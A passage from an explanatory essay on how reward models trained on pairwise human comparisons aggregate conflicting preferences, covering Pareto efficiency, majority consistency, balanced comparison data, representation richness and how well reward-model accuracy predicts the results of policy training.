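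The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 options for polynomials of degree d, which is four for linear rewards, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. With a fixed list of options, however, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each option any reward, and training on all pairs then follows the Borda count and satisfies Pareto efficiency (own inference). The theorem still matters because a reward model scores far more responses than it could assign rewards to independently.

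Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

### Better-balanced comparisons

If the failure comes from which comparisons are in the data, changing the data may help. Hollender and Kraiczy study linear rewards when the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. They prove that training then satisfies Pareto efficiency for every pair of responses, including pairs nobody compared, as long as at least two voters differ.

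The proof shows that among parameter vectors of equal length, each voter's loss is lower when θ is closer in direction to that voter's own vector. If θ ranks a pair one way and every voter ranks it the other way, turning θ towards the change they all favour brings it closer to every voter's vector. This lowers the total loss, so the original θ wasn't the best fit.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, it is possible to say exactly which θ training selects. The loss on a comparison with reward gap z is

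log(1 + e^(−z)) = log(2 cosh(z/2)) − z/2.

The first term is the same for z and −z, so it doesn't depend on voters' preferences. With uniform directions, its average depends only on the length of θ. The average of the second term depends on how closely θ aligns with the voters' parameter vectors, each scaled to length 1. The best θ therefore points in the direction of the sum of these scaled vectors (own derivation). In this setting, training adds up voters' utilities with equal weight, after scaling each utility by the length of the voter's parameter vector.

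Later papers disagree about whether balanced data also restore pairwise majority consistency. Dong and colleagues write that reweighting the loss can enforce both axioms, while Nasipuri and colleagues write that the majority axiom still fails. Nasipuri and colleagues are correct, because the full paper proves that pairwise majority consistency fails. The abstract of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, may have caused the confusion by saying that balanced data recover "the axiomatic guarantees".

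The formula for θ shows why. In my own example, two voters have parameters (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), so training returns a multiple of (2, 1). If the features of response A minus those of response B are (1, −3), two of the three voters prefer A, but the fitted reward ranks it below B. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is desirable in this setting. With two groups of voters, it would require the reward to follow the first group completely if that group had 50.1% of the voters and ignore it completely if it had 49.9%, whereas training shifts the reward gradually as the shares change. That seems a good reason to give up the axiom here.

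| Reward | Training method | Pareto efficiency | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Individual labels | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | Majority labels | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Individual labels | No | No |
| Linear | Majority labels | No | Yes |
| Linear | Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Individual labels, balanced comparisons | Yes | No |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | Individual labels | No | No |

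(The table assumes that the data cover every pair equally and contain no ties. For linear and polynomial rewards, it also assumes that each voter's ranking is feasible.)

Real comparisons are far from balanced, because the responses come from a language model. A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-option example, this alone changes the fitted parameters to about (0.27, 1.14), which ranks c′ above c and agrees with every majority (own calculation). But equal lengths don't guarantee Pareto efficiency if the directions are uneven, and neither do uniform directions if the length of a comparison depends on its direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones to cover neglected directions, but leave open how many would be enough.

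### Do richer features make the fit worse?

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features have a cost as well as a benefit. In their model, a representation φ describes each response, and the reward is any function of φ. Responses with the same φ must have the same reward. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the reward predicts choices than someone who knew every pooled win rate, and prove that

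excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

Both parts use averaged win rates, where each win rate is replaced with its average over all the responses that have the same embedding under φ. The embedding loss is the average KL divergence between the true win rates and the averaged ones. The agreement cost is the average KL divergence between the averaged win rates and those the reward predicts.

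Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If φ maps two of them to the same value, all the averaged win rates are one half. A constant reward predicts these exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.038. If φ maps all three to different values, the embedding loss is zero. But no reward fits the cycle, and the best one is still constant, so the agreement cost is 0.038 (own calculation, for the paper's example).

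The paper also gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. A reward can match the win rates among three responses only if the log-odds around the loop add up to zero. The agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average of κ times the square of this sum, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the loop's win rates p. In the example, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and the bound is 0.012, about a third of the actual agreement cost (own calculation).

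As the representation becomes richer, the embedding loss can't rise, but more cycles can become visible. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the poorest and the richest representations can be suboptimal. They ran experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). Using two pretrained sentence encoders, they find that embedding loss falls and agreement cost rises as the number of dimensions increases. The total is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

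Cycles alone can't explain that last finding. The paper assumes that a richer representation keeps every distinction a poorer one makes, so any reward available with the poorer one is also available with the richer one. With unlimited data and the best possible reward, a richer representation therefore can't raise the total excess loss (own derivation). In the example, the total stays at 0.038 and the loss only moves from one part to the other. A rise in the experiments must come from something else, such as limited data or imperfect training.

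The loss in agreement also doesn't measure violations of the axioms. When majorities form a cycle, the majority axioms as stated here don't constrain the options in it. But merging two responses gives them equal rewards, which violates Pareto efficiency if everyone prefers one to the other (own inference). A developer who cares about the axioms therefore has a reason to prefer the richer representation.

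### Rewards with similar accuracy can train different policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy doesn't show which comparisons the model gets wrong. Suppose four responses have true values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and two reward models each get these values right except that they swap a different pair of neighbouring values, so both order five of the six pairs correctly. The table shows the average true value of the KL-regularised policies for β = 1 and a uniform base policy (own calculation).

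| Reward model | Accuracy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 2.49 |
| Swaps the best two responses | 83% | 2.09 |
| Swaps the worst two responses | 83% | 2.44 |
| No training (base policy) | – | 1.50 |

The model that swaps the worst two achieves 94% of the possible improvement, and the one that swaps the best two achieves 59%. If neither swapped pair is unanimous, both models may also satisfy Pareto efficiency.

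*Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) gave early experimental evidence that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could disagree strongly about the responses of a policy trained against one of them. Training against one reward model could raise its score without raising another's. Ensembles of several models reduced the problem, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but didn't help with errors that all of them shared. This is close to the question here because the reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed mainly in their random starting points.

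*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a theoretical reason. It proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if the reward variance described earlier is low, so a less accurate model with higher variance can do better in the same training time.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model Tulu 8B SFT against reward models with different base models, training data and settings. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

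The reward model's starting point mattered more. When it differed from the policy's, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. The gap remained under a different KL penalty. The benchmark score therefore didn't measure something that training depends on. But the reward models differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from which reward each had learned.

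It also measured only average quality on standard tests. Two policies can have the same average and still differ in whose preferences they follow, as the Borda and Copeland policies for the five-person profile do. Similar test results are therefore weak evidence that the choice of reward doesn't matter to people whose preferences conflict.

A more controlled test removes differences that come only from the scale of the rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) does this by subtracting the mean reward in each training batch and dividing by the standard deviation. It trains four small language models, of between one and three billion parameters, against reward models with a range of RewardBench 2 scores, and measures the increase in a separate ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs.

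This normalisation makes the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) identical, but it doesn't remove differences in relative spacing. In a batch with one response of each kind, (2, 1, 0) becomes (1.22, 0, −1.22), while (2, 1.9, 0) becomes (0.76, 0.65, −1.41) (own arithmetic). These two rewards are equally accurate, but a simple policy-gradient update, which makes responses with positive normalised rewards more likely, would reinforce the middle response only under (2, 1.9, 0).
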